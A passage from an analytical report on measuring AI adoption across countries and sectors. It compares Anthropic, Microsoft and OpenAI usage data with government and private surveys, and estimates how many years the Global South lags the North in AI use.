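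The index is 0.49 in the United States, 0.84 in India and 0.98 in Tanzania. Fan and Nguyen conclude that nearly all the gains in developing countries go to a small group of professionals, but that this is starting to change. The index fell in 32 of 108 countries between August and November 2025, and in 53 of 110 over the next three months.

The formula counts a group's size twice, though the example doesn't show this. A group's share of the hours already reflects its size, and the formula then multiplies by employment. Fan and Nguyen intend the index to be zero when hours are proportional to employment, but with their American figures it would be 0.11 in that case. Without the double counting, the actual American index would be 0.44 instead of 0.49.

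Anthropic's privacy rule probably distorts the results for poor countries more. Suppose a country has 300 conversations in the sample, with 60 about fixing software and six about each of 40 other tasks. Six conversations are too few to publish, so fixing software makes up all of the country's recorded use. Fan and Nguyen report that about 208,000 conversations had a task in the worldwide data but not in their country's data, mainly because of this rule. They assume the missing conversations resemble the published ones. That is least likely where use is low, because only the most common tasks are published there. The index could also fall simply because Claude use grew and more tasks passed the threshold.

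Fan and Nguyen also find that countries that score higher on an IMF index of regulatory preparation for AI get more value from it relative to GDP and spread that value more widely, even after allowing for income. This doesn't show that regulation causes the gains, since capable governments tend to have other advantages too. Concentration fell about 0.004 per quarter faster in countries where English is an official language. At that rate, closing a gap as wide as the one between Tanzania and the United States would take 30 years.

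### Who is missing from the records

Anthropic's country figures cover only Claude.ai, so their largest omission is business use, which often goes through Claude's API, a connection that lets a company's own software send requests. About three-quarters of API traffic in November 2025 was automated, compared with less than half on Claude.ai. Programming has also been moving from Claude.ai to the API, largely through a tool called Claude Code. If a country's programmers switch to Claude Code, the country's AUI could fall even as they delegate more work to Claude.

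Many Claude.ai conversations also lack a published country. Of the million sampled in February, 805,387 had one. Fan and Nguyen attribute 181,586 of the rest to countries with fewer than 200 conversations each, but that would require more than 900 such countries. Most of these conversations must lack a country for some other reason, so it is hard to judge whether leaving them out favours any country.

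OpenAI also locates people by internet address, and warns that VPNs, proxies and mobile networks can make the location wrong. Someone in a blocked country who reaches ChatGPT through a server in Singapore may count as a user in Singapore. Because Singapore has so few residents, such users could noticeably inflate its measured use.

Shared accounts distort some measures more than others. If five colleagues share a Plus subscription, OpenAI's "thinking" measure counts them as one very intensive user. Sharing is probably more common where $20 is a lot of money, which could help explain the high averages in Pakistan and Vietnam. The AUI avoids this error because it counts conversations instead of accounts.

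A company's figures for a country depend on which AI products people there choose, as well as how much they use AI. If Danish office workers moved from ChatGPT to Claude, Denmark's AUI would rise even if they used AI no more than before. Claude's popularity with programmers may be one reason the United States ranks fifth on the AUI but only 21st on Microsoft's AI User Share.

The companies' commercial interests also affect which results they emphasise. Anthropic published its Australian figures to mark the opening of a Sydney office. OpenAI released its "thinking" report alongside an expanded programme for governments. Osborne, a former British finance minister, runs that programme and warned in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) that countries could fall behind in ways that would be hard to reverse. Seven months later, OpenAI announced that the gap was closing. The two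 statements are based on different measures, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but the warning helps OpenAI sell ChatGPT to governments and the later announcement advertises how widely it is used.

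## Surveys of people and businesses, and differences between sectors

Surveys can count people who never use AI, who don't appear in AI companies' records. They can also link AI use to a person's employer and industry, and ask how often people use it. But the results depend heavily on the question and on who answers it. In March 2026 about 55% of American workers had used AI on the job, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026). In the bureau's business survey for the same month, only 19% of firms said they used AI, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a running table of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied.

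### The main surveys

That business survey is the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). The Census Bureau divides about 1.2 million businesses into six panels and questions one panel every two weeks, so each business is surveyed every 12 weeks. It covers employers of every size, but not farms. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, put the response rate at around 10%. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, counts about 20,000 replies per round, enough to keep chance errors in the national figure small. But nobody knows whether the businesses that don't reply use AI as much as those that do.

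*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) describes three wordings the bureau has used for its AI question. Until November 2025, it asked whether a business had used AI in "producing goods or services" in the last two weeks. Allen's growth figures imply that 9.6% said yes that September. The bureau then widened the question to "any of its business functions", and the first result was 17.3%, according to EIG, an American research group. The new wording therefore nearly doubled measured use in two months. Measured use then rose to 24.6% by early October 2026 under the same wording, so that increase is much more likely to be real.

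Because of an executive order from President Trump, the question has referred to "Super Intelligence or SI" since 19 October 2026, with an explanation that SI used to be called AI. The share of firms saying yes was 24.2% in the first round and 25.0% in the second, so the new name has had no obvious effect on the national figure. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) puts the share of firms that say they don't know at 13.9%, compared with 10% or 11% in late 2025. Nobody has shown that the renaming caused the increase.

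Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, publishes the share of enterprises with at least ten employees that use at least one AI technology. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) reports that this share was 13.5% in 2024 and 20% in 2025. The American figure of 18% for late 2025 covers a different set of firms. More than half of American firms have fewer than five employees, and Eurostat's figure leaves out all firms of that size. It also leaves out finance, one of the heaviest users of AI.

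Eurostat's survey of individuals asks people aged 16 to 74 about the previous three months. In 2025, 32.7% had used generative AI, and 46.1% of those users had used it for work, or about 15% of the age group. The share among workers must be higher, because many people in the age group have no job. If two-thirds of the age group works, the share among workers is about 23%.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, collects national results like these in one database and also focuses on firms with ten or more employees. This makes firm sizes comparable across countries, but doesn't correct for differences in the questions each country asked.

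Surveys of workers vary just as much. Pew Research Center's *About 1 in 5 U.S. workers now use AI in their job* counts people who do at least some of their work with AI. A Gallup poll, described in The Common Sense's *Half Of US Workers Now Use AI At Work* (2026), includes anyone who uses AI in their job a few times a year. Bick, Blandin and Deming ask people in their online Real-Time Population Survey whether they use generative AI for their job. The table compares these with surveys of businesses and executives.

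| Who answered | What counts as use | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,010 workers (Pew) | AI does at least some of their work | September 2025 | 21% |
| 5,000 to 6,000 people (Real-Time Population Survey) | Generative AI for their job | November 2025 | 41% of workers |
| 23,717 workers (Gallup) | AI in their role, at least a few times a year | First quarter of 2026 | 50% |
| Workers (Census household survey) | AI for at least one of 11 tasks | March 2026 | 55% |
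| About 117,000 businesses (BTOS) | AI in any business function in the last two weeks | November 2025 to January 2026 | 18% of firms |
| 1,032 executives (Survey of Business Uncertainty) | Any of seven kinds of AI, including robotics | November 2025 | 69% of firms in the sample |

The household survey's list of tasks probably raises its total, because it reminds people of uses they would otherwise forget. Only 37% of workers use AI for the most common task, searching for information or technical help, according to CBS News' *How much time does AI save at work?*. The other 18 points in the total come from people who use AI only for other listed tasks.

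Much of the disagreement between surveys is about occasional users. Gallup's total is nine points higher than the Real-Time Population Survey's, but the shares who use AI daily are almost the same, at 13% and 12%. Light use is common among executives too. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two-thirds regularly used AI, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week.

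Some headline figures on AI use count households rather than individuals. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* reports that 57% of Americans have used AI tools, but that figure comes from a Census question about whether anyone in the household had used AI in the past two months. A parent who has never used AI is therefore counted if their teenager uses a chatbot for homework.

### Counting firms or counting workers

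Large firms use AI more than small ones, so a survey's estimate of adoption depends heavily on whether it gives every firm the same weight. Suppose a country has ten large firms with 90 employees each and 90 small firms with ten each. The large firms make up 10% of all firms but employ half of the 1,800 workers. If six large firms and nine small ones use AI, the adoption rate is 15% when every firm counts equally and 35% when firms are weighted by employment.

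Share of firms = (6 + 9) ÷ 100 = 15%

Share weighted by employment = (6 × 90 + 9 × 10) ÷ 1,800 = 35%

The 35% is the share of workers whose employer uses AI, but many of them may never use it themselves. Suppose half of the 630 people at those 15 firms use AI, and a tenth of the 1,170 people at the other firms have started using it on their own.

Share of workers = (315 + 117) ÷ 1,800 = 24%

A newspaper could accurately report that AI use in this country is 15%, 24% or 35%.

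American employment is even more concentrated. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of all firms but employ 56.2% of workers. Willison calculated that AI use averaged 40.7% among these firms, and between 21% and 28% among firms with fewer than 100 employees, in the 12 weeks to early October 2026.

Allen thinks American surveys disagree probably mainly because their samples and weighting differ. The widest gap is between the BTOS figure of 18% of firms and the Survey of Business Uncertainty's employment-weighted figure of 78%. But weighting explains less of this gap than Allen suggests. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* also weights the BTOS by employment, which raises its figure from 18% to 32% and closes 14 points of the 60-point gap.

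The questions probably explain much of the rest. The Survey of Business Uncertainty gives executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics and autonomous vehicles, so a firm can count as a user without using a chatbot. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the survey's weighted figure for text-generating language models alone is 54%. Allen also suggests that BTOS respondents may still ignore minor uses, and that senior executives may feel pressure to report AI use as a sign of efficiency.

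Payment records from Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and expense software, also give a high figure. More than half of Ramp's business customers paid for an AI product or service in September 2026, more than twice the BTOS rate, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Those customers are probably keener on new software than the average small business.

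### Use that employers don't know about

Allen cites early surveys in which a significant amount of AI use at work happened without the knowledge or approval of managers or IT departments. But Allen doubts that such use still explains much of the difference between surveys, because executives now report high adoption.

That argument is weaker for the BTOS, where firms report much lower use. In Bonney and colleagues' analysis, 23% of firms, which together employed 41% of workers, reported that at least one worker used generative AI for their tasks. At about the same time, 41% of workers in the Real-Time Population Survey said they used it. Both figures could be right only if almost everyone at those firms used generative AI. Even if we count only the 35% of workers who had used it in the previous week, about 86% of the staff at those firms would have to be users.

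More likely, many firms don't know that their staff use AI, or don't think it worth reporting. The workers' survey may also overstate use because it runs online, but the Census Bureau's household survey gives an even higher figure. The BTOS excludes self-employed people with no staff, but they make up too little of the American workforce to explain much of the gap. An inspector who asks employers for a list of their AI systems would therefore miss a clerk who pastes customers' letters into a personal chatbot account.

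### Differences between sectors

By spring 2026, 39.7% of American firms in information, which includes software publishers and telecoms, used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The share was 33.9% in finance and insurance and about 14% in retail, compared with 19.8% for all firms. The range often cited in early 2026, from 18% in information to 1.4% in construction and agriculture, is out of date. The increase since then reflects both real growth and the wider survey question.

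Construction, agriculture and transport still lag in AI use, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Because the BTOS excludes farms, its agriculture category consists mainly of forestry, fishing and services to farmers.

The table compares the share of firms that use AI with the share of workers who use generative AI for their job, both from late 2025. The manufacturing figures are calculated from growth rates that Allen reports.

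| Sector | Firms | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 37% | 70% |
| Professional services | 33% | 62% |
| Finance and insurance | 30% | 63% |
| Real estate and rental | 24% | 58% |
| Wholesale trade | 13% | 48% |
| Manufacturing | 12% | 40% |
| Hotels and restaurants | 8% | 21% |
| All sectors | 18% | 41% |

Few manufacturing firms report using AI, but two in five manufacturing workers use it. When the BTOS asked about AI use in any business function instead of in production, the measured rate rose by 47% in professional services and by 159% in manufacturing. This suggests that many manufacturers use AI for marketing or paperwork before they use it on the production line.

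A national average can hide heavy AI use in one regulated sector. If finance makes up 5% of a country's firms and the share of those firms using AI rises from 34% to 100%, the national figure rises by only 3.3 points. The average for finance can also hide how widely the biggest banks use AI. Bonney and colleagues report that 50% to 60% of very large firms in finance, information and professional services use it. Europe's enterprise figure excludes finance, so it can't show heavy use there.

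Health care is similarly mixed. In the last BTOS round before the "Super Intelligence" wording, 27.6% of health care and social assistance businesses used AI, three points above the national rate. But Kent Applied found that AI was only about half as common in nursing homes and other residential care as in doctors' offices and outpatient clinics. The health care and social assistance category also includes child care and excludes drug companies, which count as manufacturers, so it is a poor guide to AI use in drug development.

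Even an accurate adoption rate for a sector doesn't show what firms use AI for. Among American firms that use AI, 52% use it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. Most use it in three or fewer business functions. A bank that writes advertisements with a chatbot and a bank that lets AI decide who gets a loan would both report using AI, but a mistake by the second bank's system could do customers much more harm.

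### Exposure and use in 35 European countries

Part of the difference between sectors comes from the tasks people do. Economists call a job "exposed" to AI if AI could help with its tasks, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Henseke compares exposure with actual use in 35 European countries, using the European Working Conditions Survey. Interviewers spoke face to face with about 36,600 workers, mostly in the first half of 2024. They asked whether people used AI at work that "simplifies complex mental tasks or makes recommendations", and gave ChatGPT as an example.

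The exposure measure starts from a list of tasks in the OECD's 2023 Survey of Adult Skills. Language models rated whether AI could substantially reduce the time each task takes. Henseke and colleagues combined the ratings with how often each worker did each task, and classed the top fifth of jobs as highly exposed. An occupation's score is the share of its workers whose jobs are highly exposed. IT professionals score highest, and refuse workers and kitchen assistants score near the bottom. Each occupation has the same score in every country, on the assumption that, for example, an accountant in Albania does much the same work as one in Sweden.

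Overall, 12% of workers used AI, ranging from under 3% in Bosnia and Herzegovina to about a quarter in Luxembourg. Use rose from 1.5% in the least exposed fifth of the workforce to nearly 25% in the most exposed. Workers whose exposure was one standard deviation higher, a typical difference between workers, were 10.1 percentage points more likely to use AI. This gap fell to 4.9 points after Henseke controlled for education, computer use, industry and other characteristics, so part of the gap arises because exposed jobs tend to go to educated people who work on computers.

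These levels are low compared with other European results. A telephone survey in 2024 and 2025 found that 30% of EU workers had used "AI-powered tools" for work in the previous 12 months. Its question was broader and covered a longer period, and some of its interviews took place later.

#### Why use follows exposure in some countries

Henseke also calculates how many percentage points AI use rises with each standard deviation of exposure in each country. This slope is steep where AI use is high overall, and close to zero in countries such as Romania and Portugal, where even people in highly exposed jobs rarely used AI. The correlation between a country's average use and its slope is 0.89.

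Henseke argues that this link is not automatic, because an equal percentage-point rise in every occupation would increase the average without changing the slope. That is true, but a proportional rise would make it steeper. Suppose 20% of lawyers and 2% of cleaners use AI in one country, and 10% and 1% do in another. Lawyers are ten times as likely as cleaners to use AI in both countries, but the gap is 18 percentage points in the first and nine in the second. Romania's flat slope may therefore mainly reflect how few Romanians used AI in early 2024. Montenegro and Kosovo are more interesting, because their workers used AI at moderate rates but use was only weakly related to exposure.

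Digital intensity, the share of workers who use a computer all or almost all of the time, is the strongest predictor of a country's slope. Its correlation with the slope is 0.88, so it accounts for about three-quarters of the variation between countries. This makes sense, because an office worker who fills in forms by hand has little opportunity to use a chatbot, even for suitable tasks.

Among countries with similar digital intensity, slopes are steeper where more workers had received training of any kind, not just in AI, in the past year. The correlation is 0.49, so training accounts for about a quarter of the variation that digital intensity doesn't explain, or roughly 5% of the total. Henseke interprets this as a sign that countries with good adult education are better at absorbing new technology.

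The evidence on individual workers gives less support to that interpretation. Once Henseke allowed for education, job content and how much say workers had in decisions at work, training no longer had a statistically significant effect on the link between exposure and use. Countries that train many workers may simply have employers who also encourage AI use. Henseke cites a 2026 study by Bick and colleagues in which employer encouragement was the main predictor of differences in AI use between countries. However, the reason Danish workers most often gave for not using ChatGPT was that they needed training.

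Henseke also concludes that how rich a country is does not explain the differences, because output per worker has almost no correlation with the slope (0.04) after accounting for digital intensity. But richer countries have more computer-based jobs, so holding computer use constant removes one of the main ways income could matter. The result shows that income adds little beyond its connection with computer use, but poorer countries could still be at a disadvantage.

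Men and women in the same occupations also differed in their use of AI. In the most exposed fifth of the workforce, men were 7.5 percentage points more likely than women to use it, while in the least exposed fifth there was no clear gap. By late 2025, Bick and colleagues found much smaller differences, so part of the gap may have arisen because women adopted AI later.

### Low-income countries

None of these surveys includes a low-income country. Yotzov and colleagues cover four rich countries, and the poorest places in Henseke's study are middle-income economies in the Balkans. Estimates for the poorest countries therefore rely mainly on device data and web traffic, which give widely different figures for how many people there use AI.

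Copying the American business survey, the BTOS, would do little to fill this gap because it samples employers and leaves out farms, while in many low-income countries most people work on farms or in unregistered businesses. An online survey would miss everyone without an internet connection. Face-to-face interviews like Europe's would reach them, but are slow and expensive. Henseke's paper came out in April 2026, about two years after most of the interviews. In just one of those years, the share of EU enterprises using AI rose by almost half.

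## How many years separate countries in AI use

In spring 2026, AI use in the Global South was at about the level the Global North had passed roughly two years earlier. That estimate comes from Microsoft's AI User Share, and other measures rank countries differently.

### Three ranks for the United States

The United States ranked 21st on AI User Share in the second quarter of 2026. It ranked sixth in Claude use per person on Anthropic's 2025 index, and first in total Claude use, with 21.6% of the world's total according to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*. These ranks can all be right because they are based on different measures.

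Total use depends heavily on population. Singapore uses Claude more per person than the United States does, but the United States has roughly 50 times as many people of working age. The Anthropic AI Usage Index (AUI) adjusts for this difference, and five smaller countries rank above the United States on it: Israel, Singapore, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea, in the order Anthropic gave for 2025.

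The drop from sixth to 21st has a different cause. Microsoft counts each person once, regardless of which AI service they use or how often, while the AUI counts conversations with Claude. In the first half of 2025, 40.9% of working-age people in France used AI, compared with 26.3% in the United States, yet France ranked below the United States in Claude use per person. The average American AI user must therefore have had more than one and a half times as many Claude conversations as the average French one. Either American users use AI more heavily or French users more often choose another company's product, and neither measure can show which.

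Ranks on the AUI also change quickly. Australia was third in 2025 and later seventh. By July 2026 it was first, with more than six times the use expected from its population (Tarre, 2026, *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says*). Australians' working lives can't have changed that much in a year. A rank that changes this fast is a poor guide to how far ahead a country is, and no rank can be converted into years.

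### Predicting AI use from jobs

The companies' measures disagree about the United States but share a broad pattern, which *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, July 2026) traces to the jobs people do. The study calculates how exposed each of 141 countries is to AI, meaning the share of working time that current AI could save.

The scores for each occupation come from researchers at the International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency. They started from a Polish list of 29,753 work tasks and asked 1,640 workers how far AI could automate a sample of 2,861 of them. Experts reviewed the answers, and the researchers then trained a model to score the remaining tasks. Murugan and colleagues average the scores across each country's workforce:

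national exposure = sum of (workers in each occupation × its exposure) ÷ all workers

Suppose office work has an exposure of 0.4, sales and services 0.2, and farming 0.1. In Alda, 60% of workers have office jobs, 35% work in sales and services, and 5% farm. In Bora the shares are 10%, 30% and 60%.

Alda: 0.60 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.315

Bora: 0.10 × 0.4 + 0.30 × 0.2 + 0.60 × 0.1 = 0.16

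Actual country values range from 0.14 in Burundi to 0.37 in Luxembourg, which has an unusually large financial sector. Office and other knowledge work makes up 61% of jobs in the United States, 14% in India and 5% in Mozambique.

Murugan and colleagues then test whether exposure predicts the companies' figures on AI use. R² is the fraction of the variation between countries that the fitted relationship accounts for.

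| Measure of use | What goes with 0.10 more exposure | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Claude conversations per working-age person, February 2026 | 12 times as many | 0.77 |
| Rank in ChatGPT messages per person, 2025 | A higher rank | 0.81 |
| AI User Share, first quarter of 2026 | 20 percentage points more | 0.61 |

OpenAI publishes only ranks, so the ChatGPT result can only be given in percentiles. Among the 88 countries in both datasets, the most exposed fifth has an average ChatGPT percentile of 86.5, and the least exposed fifth has an average of 14.9.

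These relationships are strong for such different measures, but exposure adds almost no explanatory power beyond simpler statistics. Once Murugan and colleagues include average income and the share of white-collar workers, adding exposure leaves R² unchanged for Claude and Microsoft and raises it by 0.001 for ChatGPT. The white-collar share alone explains 91% of the variation in exposure, so the task scores mostly reflect how much of a country's workforce does office work.

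It is harder to tell whether income or the type of work matters more for AI use. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* disputes Anthropic's claim that income explains uneven use well. Across countries, income and office work rise together so closely that it is hard to separate their effects with a regression. Comparisons between US states suggest that the type of work matters more. Anthropic found that the share of workers in computing and mathematical jobs accounts for nearly two-thirds of the variation in Claude use between states, while income predicted use less clearly.

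The study has no estimates for China, Canada or Saudi Arabia, and it assumes that a given occupation is equally exposed to AI everywhere. Exposure is also a poor guide to AI use within a country. Women are more exposed than men in 126 of the 138 countries with data, but surveys have generally found that they use AI less at work.

AI can also affect a country where few people use it. Tajikistan's direct exposure is low, at 0.222, but its migrant workers send home money equal to 47.9% of its GDP, mostly from Russia. Murugan and colleagues therefore raise Tajikistan's exposure to 0.300, about the same as Russia's. That adjustment looks too large, since remittances are only about a third of GDP and remittances combined, and a weighted average of the two countries' exposures would be closer to 0.25. Even so, Tajik families could lose income because of AI in Moscow long before anyone in their village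 uses it.

### Turning shares into years

Microsoft has published AI User Share for the Global North and South since the first half of 2025. The series is short, so the calculation below illustrates the method and gives only a very rough answer. The table combines Microsoft's figures with those that อินโฟเควสท์ reported for the latest quarter.

| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
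|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 22.9% | 24.7% | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| South | 13.1% | 14.1% | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.8 | 10.6 | 12.1 | 12.6 |
| Ratio | 1.75 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.78 |
| Gap in log-odds | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.74 |

If the first and last columns are one year apart, the North gained 5.9 points in a year and the South 3.1. On a straight line, the South's usage lag is the present gap divided by the North's pace, and its catch-up time is the gap divided by its own pace:

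usage lag = 12.6 ÷ 5.9 = 2.1 years

catch-up time = 12.6 ÷ 3.1 = 4.1 years

A logistic curve is more realistic, since adoption rarely follows a straight line for long. If everyone eventually uses AI, the curve becomes a straight line when the share is converted into log-odds:

log-odds = ln(share ÷ (1 − share))

The North's log-odds rose from −1.214 to −0.905, an increase of 0.309 over the year. The South's rose from −1.892 to −1.643, an increase of 0.249 over the same year. The gap between them is now 0.738.

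usage lag = 0.738 ÷ 0.309 = 2.4 years

catch-up time = 0.738 ÷ 0.249 = 3.0 years

The catch-up time is a year shorter than on the straight line because, on the logistic curve, adoption in the South speeds up as it approaches the steep middle. The choice of ceiling matters less. If use levels off at 60% instead of 100%, the lag is 2.3 years and the catch-up time is 3.3 years.

The interval between the first and last columns is uncertain by months, because the first column is a half-year average and the last is a quarterly average. Their midpoints are 13.5 months apart rather than 12. Using 13.5 months multiplies every estimate by 1.125, giving lags of 2.4 to 2.7 years and catch-up times of 3.3 to 4.6 years.

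#### Checking the usage lag

A more serious problem is that Microsoft's series starts too late to measure the usage lag directly. The North was already at 22.9% in the first half of 2025, when the series begins, so it passed the South's present 16.2% before then. The straight line puts that date in early 2024, but it also implies that the North's first users appeared in mid-2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released.

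ChatGPT's release in November 2022 helps bound the lag. If almost nobody used generative AI before then, the lag is at most about three and a half years. It must also be more than one year, because the North was already above 16.2% when the series began. If use in the North rose steadily from zero at ChatGPT's release to 22.9% around April 2025, it passed 16.2% in the summer of 2024, which puts the South about 1.8 years behind. This suggests that the estimates of 2.1 to 2.7 years are somewhat too long.

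Any errors in Microsoft's levels would also affect the lag. The straight-line lag would be 1.5 years if the South's true share were four points higher than 16.2%, and 2.8 years if it were four points lower. Growth rates over so short a period may not last, as Anthropic found with its forecasts for American states.

Use in the North will probably keep rising while the South catches up. If both groups kept gaining points at the same pace, the South would reach 28.8% in 2030, when the North would be at about 53%.

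A smaller share of people use AI in the South than in the North, but the South has more AI users in total. Microsoft's averages imply that it has about four-fifths of the world's working-age population and roughly two-thirds of the world's AI users.

#### Lags between individual countries

For some pairs of countries, the usage lag is short enough to measure within the series. The United States reached 33.0% in the second quarter of 2026, according to IT之家. If South Korea's use rose steadily between Microsoft's two nearest estimates, it passed that level around November 2025, which puts the United States about six months behind. A year earlier, the United States had been slightly ahead.

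South Korea's 40.6% is close to France's level in the first half of 2025, so its usage lag is a little over a year. South Korea gained 14.7 points over roughly that year and is nine points below France's current 49.6%, so its catch-up time at that pace is about seven months. This is shorter than its usage lag because South Korea is now growing faster than France did. The Global South's catch-up time is longer than its usage lag because it is growing more slowly than the Global North.

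### Whether the gap is widening

The gap between North and South has widened in percentage points, as a ratio and in log-odds, but Microsoft's description makes the change sound larger than it is. Microsoft reports that adoption in the North grew "more than twice as fast" as in the South in the first quarter of 2026. That is true in percentage points, since adoption rose by 2.8 points in the North and 1.3 in the South, but the growth rates were much closer, at 11% and 9%. Similarly, Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) described the North as growing nearly twice as fast in the second half of 2025, when use rose by about 8% in both groups.

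To see how the measures can disagree, suppose two countries follow the same logistic curve and one is always the same number of years behind. At three points along the curve, the gap looks like this:

| Leader | Follower | Percentage points | Ratio | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 10 | 2.0 | 0.81 |
| 36% | 20% | 16 | 1.8 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 80% | 10 | 1.1 | 0.81 |

The gap in percentage points widens while the leader is on the steep part of the curve, then narrows as the leader runs out of new users. The ratio shrinks throughout. Of the three measures, only the gap in log-odds stays the same and tracks the delay in years. The gap in percentage points should therefore widen at this stage, even if the South is no further behind in years than before.

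The increase in log-odds, from 0.68 to 0.74, is more informative. At the North's present pace, it adds about 0.2 years to the South's lag, and it means that the South started later and is also following a slower adoption curve. But the change is small and covers only one year, and the calculation assumes that both groups will eventually reach 100%. Errors in Microsoft's method that change over time could produce a difference of this size.

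### What holds use back

The table gives Microsoft's figures for the obstacles it blames for the South's lower use.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 98.1% | 88.9% |
| Internet | 90.1% | 65.7% |
| Digital skills | 70.1% | 48.2% |
| AI User Share, first quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% |

Lack of electricity is the smallest of these gaps. In the South, 34.3% of people are offline but only 11.1% have no electricity, so at least two-thirds of offline people have power at home. They may lack a signal, a device or the money for data.

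Dividing the share of people who use AI by the share who are online gives about 31% in the North and 23% in the South. This lowers the ratio between the two groups from 1.79 to 1.30, so internet access accounts for slightly more than half of the difference. The calculation is rough because the internet figures include children and pensioners, while AI User Share doesn't, and because Microsoft's device-based formula builds in part of the relationship between internet access and AI use.

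How much digital skills explain the gap in AI use depends on what the table's 48.2% figure for the South measures. If 48.2% of all people in the South have digital skills, then about 39% of people with those skills in the North use AI, compared with 32% in the South, and some other obstacle must explain the remaining gap. But Microsoft's source note describes the statistic as covering only internet users. In that case, people with digital skills use AI slightly more in the South than in the North, and there is no remaining gap to explain.

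On the first reading, about 47% of the world, or 3.8 billion people, lacks electricity, internet access or digital skills. This fits better with Microsoft's *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025), which puts the number of people who lack the basics for AI at nearly four billion.

These basics determine who can open a chatbot more than how much use they get from it. Weak management and institutions, which the World Bank lists among the barriers to AI, are more likely to hold back a company that wants to rebuild its work around AI. Jobs also affect how much use people get from a chatbot, since a farmer with a good phone and fast internet still has fewer tasks for it than an accountant does.

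### What speeds it up

Asia has 12 of the 15 economies where AI User Share rose fastest between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, led by South Korea (43%), Thailand (36%) and Japan (34%). Microsoft names better performance in local languages as one of the main causes.

The evidence is strongest for Japan and South Korea. On MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese in 2023. The next year, GPT-4o scored 89% and 80%. By August 2025, GPT-5 did about equally well in both languages on a harder version of the test. Models' scores on Japanese professional exams have risen from about 51% to over 90%. Japan's AI User Share rose by 3.4 points in the first quarter of 2026, compared with 1.5 points worldwide. IT之家 reports that Japan's share reached 24.7% in the second quarter, the largest proportional increase of any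 economy. Use in South Korea also jumped after GPT-5's release, which fits the same pattern.

Better language support can't be the whole explanation. Microsoft illustrates the improvement with a benchmark in 14 languages, but these include the main language of only three of the 15 fastest-growing economies: South Korea, Japan and El Salvador. Thai, Lao, Turkish and Mongolian are missing. The benchmark does include Swahili and Yoruba, yet no African country is among the 15. Digital Today lists other causes that Microsoft gave for Asia's growth, including long investment in digital infrastructure, national AI strategies and consumers who readily adopt new technology. Better language support probably helps most where people already have phones, fast connections and office jobs.

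Fast growth can also start from a low base. A 36% increase brought AI use in Thailand to 12.4%. InfoQuest reported 13.4% a quarter later, still well below the world average.

Free products remove another obstacle, which is price. A $20 subscription is a much larger expense for most people in Nigeria than in Norway, but anyone with an internet connection can try a chatbot for free in countries where its maker offers a free version. Free versions usually limit how much people can use them or which models they get, so they probably do more to increase the share of people who use AI than to increase how much each person uses it.

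Open-weight models may also help. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so other people can download the model and run it themselves. A local company can adapt one to its own language, and a country doesn't have to wait for an American company to open a service there. DeepSeek offers both a free chatbot and open weights. That may explain part of the jump in Microsoft's estimate for China in early 2025, though some of it may be people who switched from other Chinese chatbots.

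The World Bank argues that developing economies have the most to gain from "small AI", meaning affordable tools for specific tasks that suit local languages and needs. Open weights make such tools easier to build, but current measures would largely miss them. If a clinic runs a model on its own computer, that use doesn't appear in Microsoft's data on website visits or in Anthropic's or OpenAI's records.

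### Available in months, used unevenly for longer

Within months of their release, new AI products are usually available almost everywhere to people who are already online, as ChatGPT showed. The exceptions include countries such as China, where some companies don't offer their chatbots. But differences in how intensively countries use AI may last much longer.

Use per person varies much more than the share of people who use AI. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Economic Index* put the AUI at 4.6 in Singapore and 0.2 in Nigeria, a ratio of 23. The ratio for Microsoft's AI User Share was about seven, which implies that the average AI user in Singapore had more than three times as many Claude conversations as the average user in Nigeria. This estimate is rough because Microsoft's figure for Nigeria is an average over 12 countries and Nigerians may prefer other chatbots.

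Murugan and colleagues find the same pattern in regressions across many more countries. An increase of 0.10 in exposure is associated with 12 times as much Claude use, but an AI User Share only 20 percentage points higher. In a country that started at 10%, that would triple the number of users. Some of the gap between the two measures may arise because Claude appeals to programmers, and some because Microsoft's method makes countries look more alike than they are. Even so, a twelvefold difference is large enough that countries could still differ a lot in how intensively people use AI.

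Changes in how people use AI could widen those differences. According to Anthropic, Claude sessions increasingly consist of long tasks that an AI agent carries out with little supervision. The median chat that produces a blog post takes 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produces one takes a single human prompt. At work, a conversation that builds an app uses at least 15 times as many tokens as one that produces an explanation. Time limits how much a person can chat, but one person can run several agents at once, so the heaviest users can pull further ahead without spending more time on AI. Countries eventually converge on the share of people who use AI because that share has a ceiling, but how intensively people use AI has no similar limit.

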